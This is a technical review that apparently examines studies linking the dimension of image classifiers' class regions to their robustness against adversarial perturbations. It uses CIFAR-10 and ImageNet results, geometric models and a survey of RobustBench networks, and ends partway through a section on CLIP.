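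Accuracy on unaltered images may also account for part of the CIFAR-10-C result, because a network that classifies more of the original photographs correctly will usually also classify more of the mildly corrupted ones correctly. The noise test allows for this by subtracting accuracy on the originals. It is unclear whether the researchers made the same adjustment for CIFAR-10-C, because the main text refers to accuracy on the corrupted images, while the figure caption refers to error due to corruption.

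### From noise to adversarial attack

Fort and colleagues tested robustness to Gaussian noise and did not run any adversarial attacks. They chose Gaussian noise partly because they considered it a useful predictor of adversarial robustness, citing two earlier papers. Their study therefore links dimension to noise robustness, and any further link to adversarial robustness depends on those papers.

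One of them is by Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Their argument starts with a linear classifier, whose decision boundary is flat. Take an image that the classifier gets right, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ many times. If the classifier misclassifies a fraction μ of the noisy copies, the distance from the image to the nearest misclassified input is

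$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula does not contain the input dimension, because only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and that part has standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far.

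Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, using an attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, this error was about as far away as the linear formula predicted. Adversarial training and training on noisy images both increased the distance to the nearest error and the amount of noise the networks could tolerate. Adversarial training had the larger effect on distance, and training on noisy images had the larger effect on noise tolerance.

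These results show a real connection, but a test using noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 is a poor guide to robustness against attacks at the usual limit of 8/255. According to the formula, an image that is misclassified in 1% of its noisy copies is about 0.12 from an error. To withstand every change of up to 8/255 per colour value, an image would have to be about 1.4 from a flat boundary, if the boundary's direction is random. Random noise would practically never push an image across a boundary at that distance, which is 28 standard deviations, or even at 0.3, where an attacker could easily succeed. Two networks can therefore perform equally well in this noise and very differently under attack.

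Adversarial training does not always improve robustness to other kinds of corruption. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network for MNIST handwritten digits was more robust to small perturbations but no more robust to noise. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced accuracy under the most severe contrast corruption from about 85% to 55%.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019), the other paper that the 2022 study cites, offers an explanation for this loss. It separated image changes into high spatial frequencies, which carry fine detail, and low ones, which carry broad patterns of light and dark. Adversarial training and training on noise both made networks less sensitive to changes in fine detail and more dependent on broad patterns. This helped against noise and many kinds of blur, but did harm when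 fog or a loss of contrast altered the broad patterns. Robustness to noise therefore doesn't reliably predict robustness even to other corruptions. AutoAugment improved performance on nearly all the corruption types, so the 165 WideResNets already had some protection, whatever the dimension of their class regions.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), however, concluded in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They studied networks trained on five broad classes of ImageNet pictures and tested a wider range of everyday changes than the usual benchmarks, including rotations, translations and partly hidden objects. A later paper, *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), describes the literature as divided on whether adversarial training improves robustness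 to common corruptions.

Even if Fort and colleagues had attacked their WideResNets, they might have found no variation in robust accuracy. Their training settings do not include adversarial training, and in the study by Salvatore and colleagues, a standard WideResNet-28-10, the same architecture as one of the 11 widths, had 0% robust accuracy. If all 165 networks were close to 0% at the usual limit, their robust accuracy could not have shown a meaningful correlation with d*. Testing that relationship requires networks whose robust accuracy differs widely. When Salvatore and colleagues compared such networks, lower dimension was associated with greater robustness.

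## Geometric arguments from dimension to small perturbations

Salvatore and colleagues explain the link between lower dimension and robustness with a geometric argument. A higher-dimensional class region fills more of the input space, so any image is likely to be closer to it. If every image is close to the region of some wrong class, an attacker needs only a small change to move an image into that region. However, the distance from an image to a region also depends on the size, shape and position of the regions.

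### The ellipsoid model

To make the argument precise, Salvatore and colleagues replace the class region with a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid in D-dimensional space. Its centre c is a random point whose coordinates are uniform between 0 and 1. They derive the expected squared distance from a random image x, drawn in the same way as c, to the ellipsoid.

Each coordinate of the difference x − c has mean zero and variance 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6. The expected squared distance between the two points is therefore D/6, or 512 for CIFAR-10. The ellipsoid's extent reduces this distance. It has no thickness in D − d of the directions, so these still contribute (D − d)/6. In the other d directions, the difference has a length of about $\sqrt{d/6}$, and it adds to the distance only if the ellipsoid does not extend that far. Salvatore and colleagues approximate the ellipsoid by a ball whose radius R is the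 root mean square of the semi-axes, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{distance}^2\big] \approx \frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2.$$

In their simulation the semi-axes are uniform between 6 and 30, so R is about 19.3. Up to d ≈ 2,230 the second term is zero, and each extra dimension reduces the squared distance by 1/6. At d = 250 the formula gives 470, only slightly less than the 512 for a single random point. At d = 3,060, the participation ratio (PR) of a standard network's class regions, it gives about 13.

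The simulation confirms the downward trend but not the formula's lowest values. For full-dimensional ellipsoids, Salvatore and colleagues report a squared distance of about 50, whereas the formula gives 11. The difference comes from the ball approximation, because a random point can be outside the ellipsoid along its shorter axes even if it would be almost inside the ball. A direct calculation for an ellipsoid with these semi-axes, which is not in the paper, gives about 52.

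The model differs from a real class region in two other ways. First, its d is not a PR. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with these semi-axes has a PR of only about 2,100, because the axes are unequal. Second, Salvatore and colleagues chose the semi-axes to match their estimate of the volume of a standard network's region, but the resulting ellipsoid has more than $10^{200}$ times the volume of the cube of valid images, and a real class region has to fit inside that cube.

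### Comparison with the attack limit

The largest change within the 8/255 limit moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 1.74, so the squared distance is about 3.0.

| | Squared distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Between two random points | 512 | 22.6 |
| To an ellipsoid with d = 250 | 470 | 21.7 |
| To an ellipsoid with d = 3,060, direct calculation | 53 | 7.3 |
| To an ellipsoid with d = 3,060, formula | 13 | 3.6 |
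| Largest change within 8/255 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

With these semi-axes, the ellipsoid is typically out of the attacker's reach at every value of d. Even if the semi-axes were unlimited, which would remove the second term, the squared distance would fall to 3.0 only at d ≈ 3,054. Reducing d from 3,000 to 250 would therefore not change whether an attack succeeds. The model explains why a random image tends to be closer to a higher-dimensional region, but not why standard networks have a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255.

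Unlike the attacker in the model, a real attacker can aim for any of nine wrong classes and only has to make one of them the most probable, rather than 90% probable. Being able to choose a class would help little in the model, because at d = 250 the squared distance typically varies by only about 10 around its mean of 470. The success of real attacks must depend largely on how a network's class regions are arranged around photographs, an arrangement the model treats as random.

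### Counterexamples

A classifier might label an image "bright" if its average value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise, with high confidence almost everywhere. Each class region then fills about half of the cube and has a PR of about 3,071, which is nearly the maximum. If all photographs have an average below 0.3 or above 0.7, an attacker has to change the average by at least 0.2, or 51/255, to change the label. The classifier is therefore perfectly robust to attacks at 8/255 on these photographs, despite the high PR of its class regions.

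The same classifier is fragile on random noise because the average of 3,072 random values is typically within 0.005 of the boundary, so an attack at 8/255 almost always succeeds. A second classifier only checks whether the first colour value is above 0.5. Its class regions have the same volume and almost the same PR, but only about 6% of noise images are within 8/255 of its boundary. Two classifiers can therefore differ greatly in how often they are vulnerable, even when their class regions have the same volume and nearly the same dimension.

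A high PR doesn't guarantee that the region is close to random points. A class region made up of tiny balls around a million random noise images would have a PR of about 3,063, but the squared distance from a new noise image to the nearest ball would be about 460. That distance is roughly what the formula gives for a 250-dimensional ellipsoid.

Conversely, a region can have a low dimension and still be close to every photograph. Suppose the photographs lie on a ten-dimensional flat sheet, and the region of a wrong class is a thin sheet parallel to it at a distance of 0.01. This region also has a PR of about 10, but an attacker can reach it from any photograph. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) notes, in its review of earlier work, that nearby adversarial examples imply that decision boundaries pass very close to the images. The region behind such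 a boundary can be thin or thick.

Low dimension is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general version of the first example. If the images of two classes are at least 2ε apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearer class makes no mistakes on images moved by less than ε. Its two regions fill the input space, so both are full-dimensional. However, the paper proves that the number of weights a network needs to represent such a classifier may have to grow exponentially with the input dimension, even when a flat boundary separates the classes.

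### Volume and concentration of measure

The argument works better with volume in place of dimension. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use an isoperimetric inequality, a lower bound on how fast a set grows when every point within some distance of it is added. If a region fills a fraction V of the cube of valid images, the fraction of the cube within a straight-line distance ε of the region is at least

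$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(V) + \sqrt{2\pi}\,\epsilon\right).$$

This bound does not depend on the input dimension $D$, whereas the typical distance between two random points grows as $\sqrt{D/6}$. At least half of all points in the cube lie within 1.74 of a region that fills one part in 150,000 of it. Even if the region fills only $10^{-100}$ of the cube, half of all points lie within 8.5 of it. This tendency for most points to be close to any set that is not too small is called concentration of measure.

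Three assumptions would turn this result into an explanation of fragility:

- Inputs are bounded, so that a region's volume is a share of a finite total.
- The inputs outside the correct class take up a large share of the cube. Having many classes helps, because with ten classes at least nine fill no more than half of the cube each.
- Photographs are placed as if at random relative to the class regions. The brightness classifier is robust on its photographs because they violate this assumption.

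A high PR guarantees none of these. The result is also much weaker for attacks that limit the change to each value. If a region fills half of the cube, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues guarantees only that at least about 6% of the region's points are within 8/255 of another region. The classifier that checks one colour value is exactly this vulnerable on noise, so improving the guarantee requires further assumptions.

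Shafahi and colleagues allow for uneven data by assuming that the density of a class is nowhere more than U times the uniform density. If the class's region fills at most half of the cube, the probability that a random image from the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within a distance ε is at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

This version uses the exponent as corrected by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. For uniform data, U = 1 and the probability is at least 99.3% at ε = 1. For photographs, U is enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fitted a box around at least 30,000 images per class and found that, for seed photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, the box filled only about $10^{-1067}$ of the cube on average. The theorem then guarantees nothing unless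 the attacker can change every value by about half of its range. The true volume may be larger, because the images for each class were altered copies of only 300 originals, but the theorem still does not explain attacks at 8/255.

Shafahi and colleagues also consider a classifier that can output "don't know". Its class regions could be very small, but an attacker could still do harm by pushing images out of them. A network with small, low-dimensional regions of high confidence has a similar weakness, because an attack counts as successful even if the wrong prediction has low confidence.

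### Error rates and thin data

Earlier theory explained adversarial examples by a small error rate rather than by the size of a class region. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. One network made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet an attack confined to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

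They prove that if a network classifies a fraction p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{n}$ in n dimensions. For n = 500, this limit is about 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and 0.23 at one error in 10 million, so making errors 100,000 times rarer only roughly doubles it. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the bound to other distributions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues summarise related work in which Alhussein, Hamza and Omar Fawzi proved that every classifier has adversarial examples if a smooth function generates the images from Gaussian noise.

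The bound of Gilmer and colleagues allows robustness if the classifier makes no errors. With unlimited training data, a simpler network learned a boundary that lay entirely between the two spheres. The regions on both sides of this boundary are full-dimensional, yet the trained network has no adversarial examples on the data.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, focus on the codimension of the set of natural images. If these images form a thin sheet, a classifier can be correct everywhere on it and wrong just beside it. When the codimension is high, there are many directions off the sheet. To be robust within a distance ε, the classifier must be correct throughout a tube of radius ε around the sheet, and this tube has the full dimension D.

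A robust class region must therefore have some thickness in every direction, but this need not raise its PR much. If the photographs in a class have a PR of 10 and an average variance of 0.05 per colour value, adding random changes of up to 8/255 to every value raises the PR only to about 10.1. The argument is therefore compatible with a robust network whose class regions have nearly as low a PR as the photographs.

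Salvatore and colleagues object that the low dimension of the data cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because other researchers have found them on the manifold of natural images as well. They also distinguish their explanation from theories based on the dimension of the data or the input space. Developers can change the dimension of class regions through training, but they cannot easily change the dimension of the data or the input space.

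### Attacks confined to a random slice

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, calculate how far an attacker has to go when restricted to a random m-dimensional slice through the image. If r is the distance to the nearest error in the full space, the distance within the slice is about

$$r_m \approx \sqrt{\frac{D}{m}}\; r.$$

For a flat boundary, the formula follows from the angle between the slice and the shortest path to the boundary. As in the cone example, the cosine of this angle is about $\sqrt{m/D}$, so the attacker has to go about $\sqrt{D/m}$ times as far. Fawzi and colleagues prove a similar result for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough.

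They tested the formula on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using slices with between 1/100 and 1/4 as many dimensions as the input. On average, the measured distance was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted distance. If a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 from its nearest error, the nearest error is about 1.0 away within a random 30-dimensional slice and about 5.5 away along a random line.

These results matter for the dimension argument because a nearly flat boundary makes the region on the other side look like a half-space, which is full-dimensional however far it is from the image. Fort and colleagues could also use the formula in their slicing method, by recording the shortest distance to an error within each slice and multiplying it by $\sqrt{d/D}$. This would estimate the adversarial distance r, which the cutting-plane dimension does not measure.

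### Higher-resolution inputs

Many researchers have suspected that input dimension itself makes networks fragile. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019) proves that, for many standard architectures with random initial weights, the sum of the absolute gradients of the loss with respect to the inputs grows as $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the input dimension. This sum determines how much the loss can rise when each input value changes by up to a small fixed amount. It is about seven times as large for a 224 by 224 image as for a CIFAR-10 image. The paper's experiments indicate that this dependence persists after both ordinary and robust training, although stronger regularisation weakens it. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) also studies networks with random weights, using a geometric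 argument based on concentration of measure.

Shafahi and colleagues show that a higher input dimension need not make robust classification harder. They enlarge MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels, and prove that the best achievable robustness per pixel stays the same. Digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 image, but networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool than networks trained on these digits, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater complexity of the photographs.

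In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested how resolution affects robustness on real images. They shrank the images in three datasets to four sizes between 64 by 64 and 400 by 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks with four architectures and four defence settings, including no defence. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table shows the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes. The last column is calculated from their figures.

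| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | Reduction | Increase in total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30 (dishes) | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6-fold | 7.0-fold |
| VegSeed (vegetable seeds) | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 15-fold | 2.5-fold |
| ResynthDB (AI-generated images) | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 23-fold | 1.7-fold |

Fooling a classifier took a smaller change per value on the larger images but a greater total distance, because these images have 39 times as many values. If resolution had no effect, as with the enlarged MNIST digits, the mean squared change would stay constant. If the total distance stayed constant, as in the bounds for uniform data, the mean squared change would fall 39-fold. All three results lie between these two cases.

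Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks. They varied the input dimension but did not measure the dimension of the class regions, so their experiment cannot show whether the class regions' dimension affects robustness when the input dimension is fixed. Testing that requires comparing different networks on images of the same size.

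## A survey of released classifiers: lower dimension with more adversarial robustness

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers that other researchers had already trained. They hypothesise that adversarial examples exist because class regions have too high a dimension. From this they predicted that networks with higher robust accuracy would have lower-dimensional class regions, and that a random image would be farther from a region of lower dimension. Both predictions held on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

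Most of the networks come from RobustBench, a leaderboard that also offers robust networks for download. One of the 18 is a standard WideResNet-28-10, and the other 17 come from research on adversarial defences published between 2019 and 2024.

### Sampling a class region by gradient ascent

The participation ratio (PR) and the two-nearest-neighbour estimate (2NN) both require many points from the class region. Salvatore and colleagues find each point with a separate search:

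1. Draw a noise image $x_0$, with each of its 3,072 values uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the log-probability of the target class k, and take a step of size α in that direction.
3. Clip any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, so that the result is a valid image.
4. Stop if the probability of class k has reached 90%. Otherwise repeat from step 2, up to a maximum number of steps.

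In symbols, one step is

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\nabla_x \log p_k(x_t)\big).$$

The logarithm helps at the start of a search, when the probability of class k may be close to zero. The gradient of the probability is then usually tiny, but the gradient of its logarithm can still be large enough to follow.

The procedure resembles a standard adversarial attack that starts from noise and has no limit on how far the image may move. Unlike the searches of Fort and colleagues, it can use all 3,072 directions, but it can't leave the range of valid pixel values.

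Salvatore and colleagues drew up to a million samples per class, or as many as 180 million searches for the 18 networks. Plain gradient ascent did not always reach 90%, so they sometimes switched to the Adam optimiser or added noise or momentum. They needed noise or momentum mostly for the more robust networks, so the sampling procedure differs somewhat between fragile and robust networks.

### Dimension and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

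The class regions of the standard WideResNet-28-10, which has no robustness, have a PR of about 3,060 and a 2NN estimate of at least 500. The photographs in a single class have a PR of about 10 and a 2NN estimate of a little over 20. The class regions of the most robust networks fall in between, with an average PR of about 250 and a 2NN estimate of about 150.

A PR of 3,060 is almost the maximum. A million images of pure noise would give the same value, so the starting points of the searches may account for much of this high PR.

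Across the 18 networks, both estimates fell as robust accuracy rose. The table gives figures for four of them, under their RobustBench names. The figures for the last two are for classes whose regions have a particularly low dimension.

| Network | Robust accuracy | PR of class regions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | About 3,060 on average |
| Wong2020Fast | 43.21% | From 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) |
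| Wu2020Adversarial_extra | 60.04% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) |
| Peng2023Robust | 71.07% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) |

The relationship is far from linear. Every class region of Wong2020Fast has a PR of at least 1,397, so the average PR fell by at most about half over the first 43 percentage points of robust accuracy. It fell more than fivefold over the next 30 or so points, between Wong2020Fast and the most robust networks. The frog region of Wong2020Fast has almost the same PR as the class regions of the standard network, so a network can gain a good deal of robustness while at least one of its class regions keeps nearly full dimension.

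The PR estimates had levelled off by a million samples, but the 2NN estimates were still rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples. The networks ranked in the same order at every sample size, so the ranking appears stable at the scales that a million samples can resolve. Salvatore and colleagues expect it to hold with more samples, but it can only do so over a limited range, because with unlimited samples every 2NN estimate would reach 3,072.

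### Distance from noise and from photographs

To test the second prediction, Salvatore and colleagues measured the squared distance from each starting noise image to the point where the search ended. It was close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions and rose to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. The direction of this trend agrees with their ellipsoid model.

The searches follow the gradient, which need not lead to the nearest point of the region, so these figures are upper bounds on the true distance. The bound is probably loose for the most robust networks, where the searches ended at a squared distance of about 600. The colour values of CIFAR-10 photographs have a standard deviation of about 0.25, which puts a typical photograph at a squared distance of about 450 from a noise image. If a network is more than 90% confident about even one typical photograph of a class, the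 class region is within that distance of noise.

Robustness concerns photographs rather than noise, so Salvatore and colleagues repeated the searches with the truck region as the target, starting from photographs of the other nine classes. Across networks, these distances correlated strongly with the distances from noise and were consistently slightly shorter. The researchers conclude that distance from noise is a good proxy for distance from photographs.

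The measured distance reflects how far a typical search goes before the network becomes highly confident in one particular class, whereas an attacker needs only a short route to any wrong class. A perturbation within the 8/255 limit has a squared length of at most about 3.0, and 29% of test images are either misclassified by Peng2023Robust from the start or vulnerable to an attack within this limit. The measured distance can be large on average even if a substantial minority of photographs are very close to a decision boundary.

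### Replication on ImageNet

To check that the results were not limited to small images, Salvatore and colleagues sampled 13 ImageNet networks. They required at least 70% accuracy on unaltered images to reduce the influence of differences in ordinary accuracy. Because searches in 150,528 dimensions take a lot of computation, the researchers covered only nine classes and used only the PR.

The standard network, a ResNet-50, classified 76.52% of unaltered images correctly and 0% under attack. Its class regions had a PR above 130,000, compared with about 20 for photographs of a single class. The PR again fell as robust accuracy rose, and the distance from noise increased as the PR fell.

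The estimate of 130,000 for the ResNet-50 is a lower bound, because it was still rising at a million samples. According to Chun and colleagues' correction, a million images of pure noise, whose true PR is 150,528, would have a measured PR of about 130,800. The ResNet-50's class regions may therefore have almost the maximum PR. The estimates for the robust networks had levelled off, so undersampling does not explain their lower values.

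### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues call the gap in dimension between networks and photographs "exponential misalignment". Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so a moderate difference in dimension can mean an enormous difference in the number of images.

Suppose a set has only two distinguishable positions along each dimension. A ten-dimensional set then contains 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, distinguishable images. A 250-dimensional set contains about 10⁷⁵, and a 3,060-dimensional set about 10⁹²¹. By this estimate, even the most robust networks confidently recognise cats in far more images than people do. Salvatore and colleagues report a similar gap for CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions.

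This calculation assumes that the set is wide enough in each direction to contain noticeably different images, which a high PR does not guarantee. The comparison also uses the photographs in a dataset to represent everything people would recognise. People can recognise a cat in a drawing or a very noisy photograph, so the human equivalent of a class region is larger than the set of photographs.

### Comparing the regions with photographs in more detail

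Two sets can have the same dimension but extend in different directions, so Salvatore and colleagues also compared the covariance matrices of the samples with those of photographs. In photographs of trucks, the variance differs greatly between directions and falls below one millionth in some. In the truck region of a standard network, nearly all the variances are around 0.1, so the region extends about equally far in nearly every direction. The variances are more spread out in robust networks, but even the most robust ones lack the long tail of tiny variances found in photographs.

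Next, they compared the k directions that account for 90% of the variance of the photographs with the k directions in which the class region varies most. Their alignment score is the average cosine of the principal angles between the subspaces that the two sets of directions span. It is 1 if the subspaces are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Random subspaces also score above 0, with an expected score of about 0.15 when k is 98, the number that Fort and colleagues report for a CIFAR-10 class.

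Standard networks scored no better than chance, and the most robust networks scored only slightly better. Chance-level scores are expected for standard networks, because their regions vary about equally in all directions and the choice of the top k is almost arbitrary. Robust networks' class regions have a much lower dimension, so their low scores show that these regions extend in mostly different directions from those in which photographs vary. When Salvatore and colleagues included more of a region's directions in the comparison, the score rose about as fast as it would have with random directions.

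The survey also measured how strongly the samples vary at different spatial frequencies. In natural images, power is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the frequency, so broad patterns are much stronger than fine detail. Samples from standard networks have a flat spectrum, like white noise. The spectrum becomes steeper as robust accuracy increases, but never fully matches that of natural images.

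The samples also have more overall power than photographs. Salvatore and colleagues say this is probably because most of the volume of a high-dimensional cube is near its corners, where pixel values are extreme, and because gradient ascent tends to exaggerate whatever raises the class probability. Gradient ascent is the search method, so some of the difference between samples and photographs may come from the search rather than from the class regions.

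Nearly all individual samples resemble noise, including every sample shown from Wong2020Fast, despite its robust accuracy of 43.21%. Recognisable animals appear only in the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks. Wu2020Adversarial_extra produced a dog and a horse, and Peng2023Robust produced a horse, a dog and a deer. These images come from the five regions with PRs between 80 and 307 in the table above. On ImageNet, samples from the lower-dimensional regions of highly robust networks contain textures, parts of objects and coherent patches of colour.

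Salvatore and colleagues call these cases "sparks of alignment". They suggest that when the dimension of a class region approaches that of photographs, the images in it also begin to make sense to people. However, all of the recognisable samples come from robust networks, and the survey includes no fragile network with low-dimensional class regions, so it cannot separate the effect of low dimension from that of robust training.

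### The argument for dimensional alignment

From these results, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that "adversarial robustness cannot be attained without dimensional alignment" between networks and people. In other words, networks will remain vulnerable to adversarial examples until their class regions have about as low a dimension as the sets of images that people assign to the same classes. In the body of the study, they more cautiously describe dimensional alignment as a likely prerequisite.

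Three points support this conclusion. The standard network has no robustness and nearly full-dimensional class regions, whereas all the networks with high robust accuracy have much lower-dimensional class regions. This correlation appeared even though the networks' developers were not trying to reduce dimension. The conclusion could also explain why progress on adversarial examples has been slow since their discovery more than a decade ago. The best networks still have a PR about 25 times that of photographs, so most of the necessary reduction may not have happened yet.

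Salvatore and colleagues also use the fall in dimension to argue against Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who claim that networks are fragile because they rely on "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the class but that people do not notice. Salvatore and colleagues respond that this alone would not explain why the whole class region of a robust network has a lower dimension. Their objection has some force, because if a network merely ignored a pattern, adding it to an image would not reduce the network's confidence, and the class region would extend freely in that direction. For the dimension to fall, changes to the image in many directions must reduce the network's confidence.

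Low dimension cannot be necessary for robustness in every possible classifier, since the brightness classifier is a counterexample. The claim is more plausible for networks that distinguish animals and vehicles in photographs, but there it depends on the pattern in the survey, to which the frog region of Wong2020Fast is a partial exception. No network in the survey has both a robust accuracy above 70% and an average PR in the thousands. Finding such a network would count strongly against the claim.

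### Limits of the survey

The 18 networks differ in many ways besides dimension, including architecture, loss function and training data. Some of the most robust ones trained on additional images generated by diffusion models. Salvatore and colleagues interpret this method as bringing class regions closer to the distribution of real images. But the extra data might improve robustness in some other way and lower the dimension as a side effect.

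RobustBench collects networks because they are robust, so a fragile network with low-dimensional class regions would be unlikely to appear there. The survey could therefore find robust networks with high-dimensional regions, which would contradict the claim that low dimension is necessary for robustness, but it provides little evidence about whether low dimension is sufficient. Only one of the 18 CIFAR-10 networks is a standard one, so there is also little evidence about how much dimension varies among fragile networks.

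Salvatore and colleagues left out networks that use gradient masking because the gradients of such networks carry little useful information, which makes gradient ascent towards a class region slow. Gradient masking can hide adversarial examples from an attacker without removing them. The survey also does not include randomised smoothing, a defence that averages predictions over noisy copies of an image. It would be a useful test case because its provable guarantee comes from the averaging rather than from training on attacked images.

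The searches failed completely for two of the 180 combinations of network and class: the dog region of a 2023 WideResNet-28-10 and the horse region of a larger 2024 WideResNet-94-16. Dogs and horses have some of the lowest-dimensional regions in the other robust networks, so these two regions may well have had a low PR too. If so, leaving them out raised those networks' average PR, which would slightly weaken the correlation rather than create it.

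Comparing classes within one network would avoid some of these problems, because the architecture, training data and defence would be the same. If high dimension makes a class easier for an attacker to reach, successful attacks on Wong2020Fast should make it classify images as frogs more often than as dogs, after allowing for how similar the original images are to each class. Salvatore and colleagues found large differences in dimension between the classes of a single network, but they compared each class's dimension only with the whole network's robust accuracy.

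The direction of cause and effect would still be uncertain. Adversarial training makes a network respond less to small changes, so a search that starts from noise has to go farther before the network becomes confident. The lower dimension could be a by-product of this weaker response, in which case reducing the dimension by other means might not improve robustness.

*Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* argues that the dimension of the responses in a network's hidden layers influences what adversarial training achieves. According to the paper, vision models have a low dimension in their earlier layers, which favours adversarial examples that lie off the manifold of natural data. Training on these examples improves robustness, whereas training on adversarial examples that lie on the manifold improves generalisation. The argument does not extend to the dimension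 of class regions in input space, which is a different quantity.

A more direct test of Salvatore and colleagues' hypothesis would be to train networks with a penalty on the dimension of their class regions, without showing them any attacked images. If the networks' robust accuracy rose well above 0%, that would be evidence that lower dimension itself improves robustness. If the dimension fell but robust accuracy stayed near zero, low dimension would not be sufficient for robustness, though it could still be necessary.

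## Convolutional networks and transformers compared

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image, using the same weights at every position. Each filter responds only to a small neighbourhood of pixels, so the network combines information from distant parts of the image only after several layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and adds information about the patch's position. In each layer, an operation called self-attention then updates every patch with a weighted average over all the patches, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. Opposite corners of the image can therefore affect each other from the first layer.

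All 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers in the 2026 survey are convolutional, as are nearly all the networks in the 2022 experiments. The relationships those studies found might therefore be specific to convolutional networks.

### Slices through four architectures

Fort and colleagues applied their slicing method to four kinds of network on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Design | Training data | Accuracy on test images |
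|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCNN | Four convolutional layers | CIFAR-10 | Above 76% |
| ResNet20 | 20-layer convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | Above 90% |
| WideResNet-28-K | 28-layer convolutional network | CIFAR-10 | Rises with width |
| Vision Transformer | Patches and self-attention | ImageNet, then CIFAR-10 | Above 97% |

In all four architectures, the cutting-plane dimension d* was far below 3,072, so the class regions had nearly full dimension. Fort and colleagues plot estimates for each architecture but do not claim that any has higher-dimensional class regions than another. The transformer result shows that nearly full dimension is not a by-product of convolution.

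The comparison cannot show much more, because the transformer differs from the other networks in several ways at once. Fort and colleagues used a version pretrained on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The other three networks learned from 50,000 photographs at most. In the training-set experiment, training the same architecture on more images lowered d*, so the transformer's low d* could come from pretraining alone. The transformer's accuracy is also more than 20 percentage points above the figure given for SimpleCNN, and in most of the 2022 experiments accuracy and dimension rose together.

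The class regions of ResNet20 all have a dimension above 3,000, out of a possible 3,072, so those of any other architecture can exceed them by less than 72.

Fort and colleagues could have separated the effect of architecture from that of pretraining by pretraining a ResNet on the same ImageNet photographs and fine-tuning it in the same way. They could also have trained a transformer on CIFAR-10 alone, but it would probably have been less accurate than a ResNet, so the two models would again have differed in accuracy.

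### The regions of CLIP

Salvatore and colleagues measured a transformer in a different setting. OpenAI's CLIP has an image encoder f and a text encoder g, which turn images and captions into vectors of the same length. The cosine of the angle between an image's vector and a caption's vector measures how well the two match. To classify an image with CLIP, one writes a caption for each class and picks the class whose caption has the highest cosine with the image.

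Salvatore and colleagues define the region for a caption t without reference to any other caption:

$$\left\{x \in [0,1]^D : \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t)\|} \ge 0.6\right\}.$$

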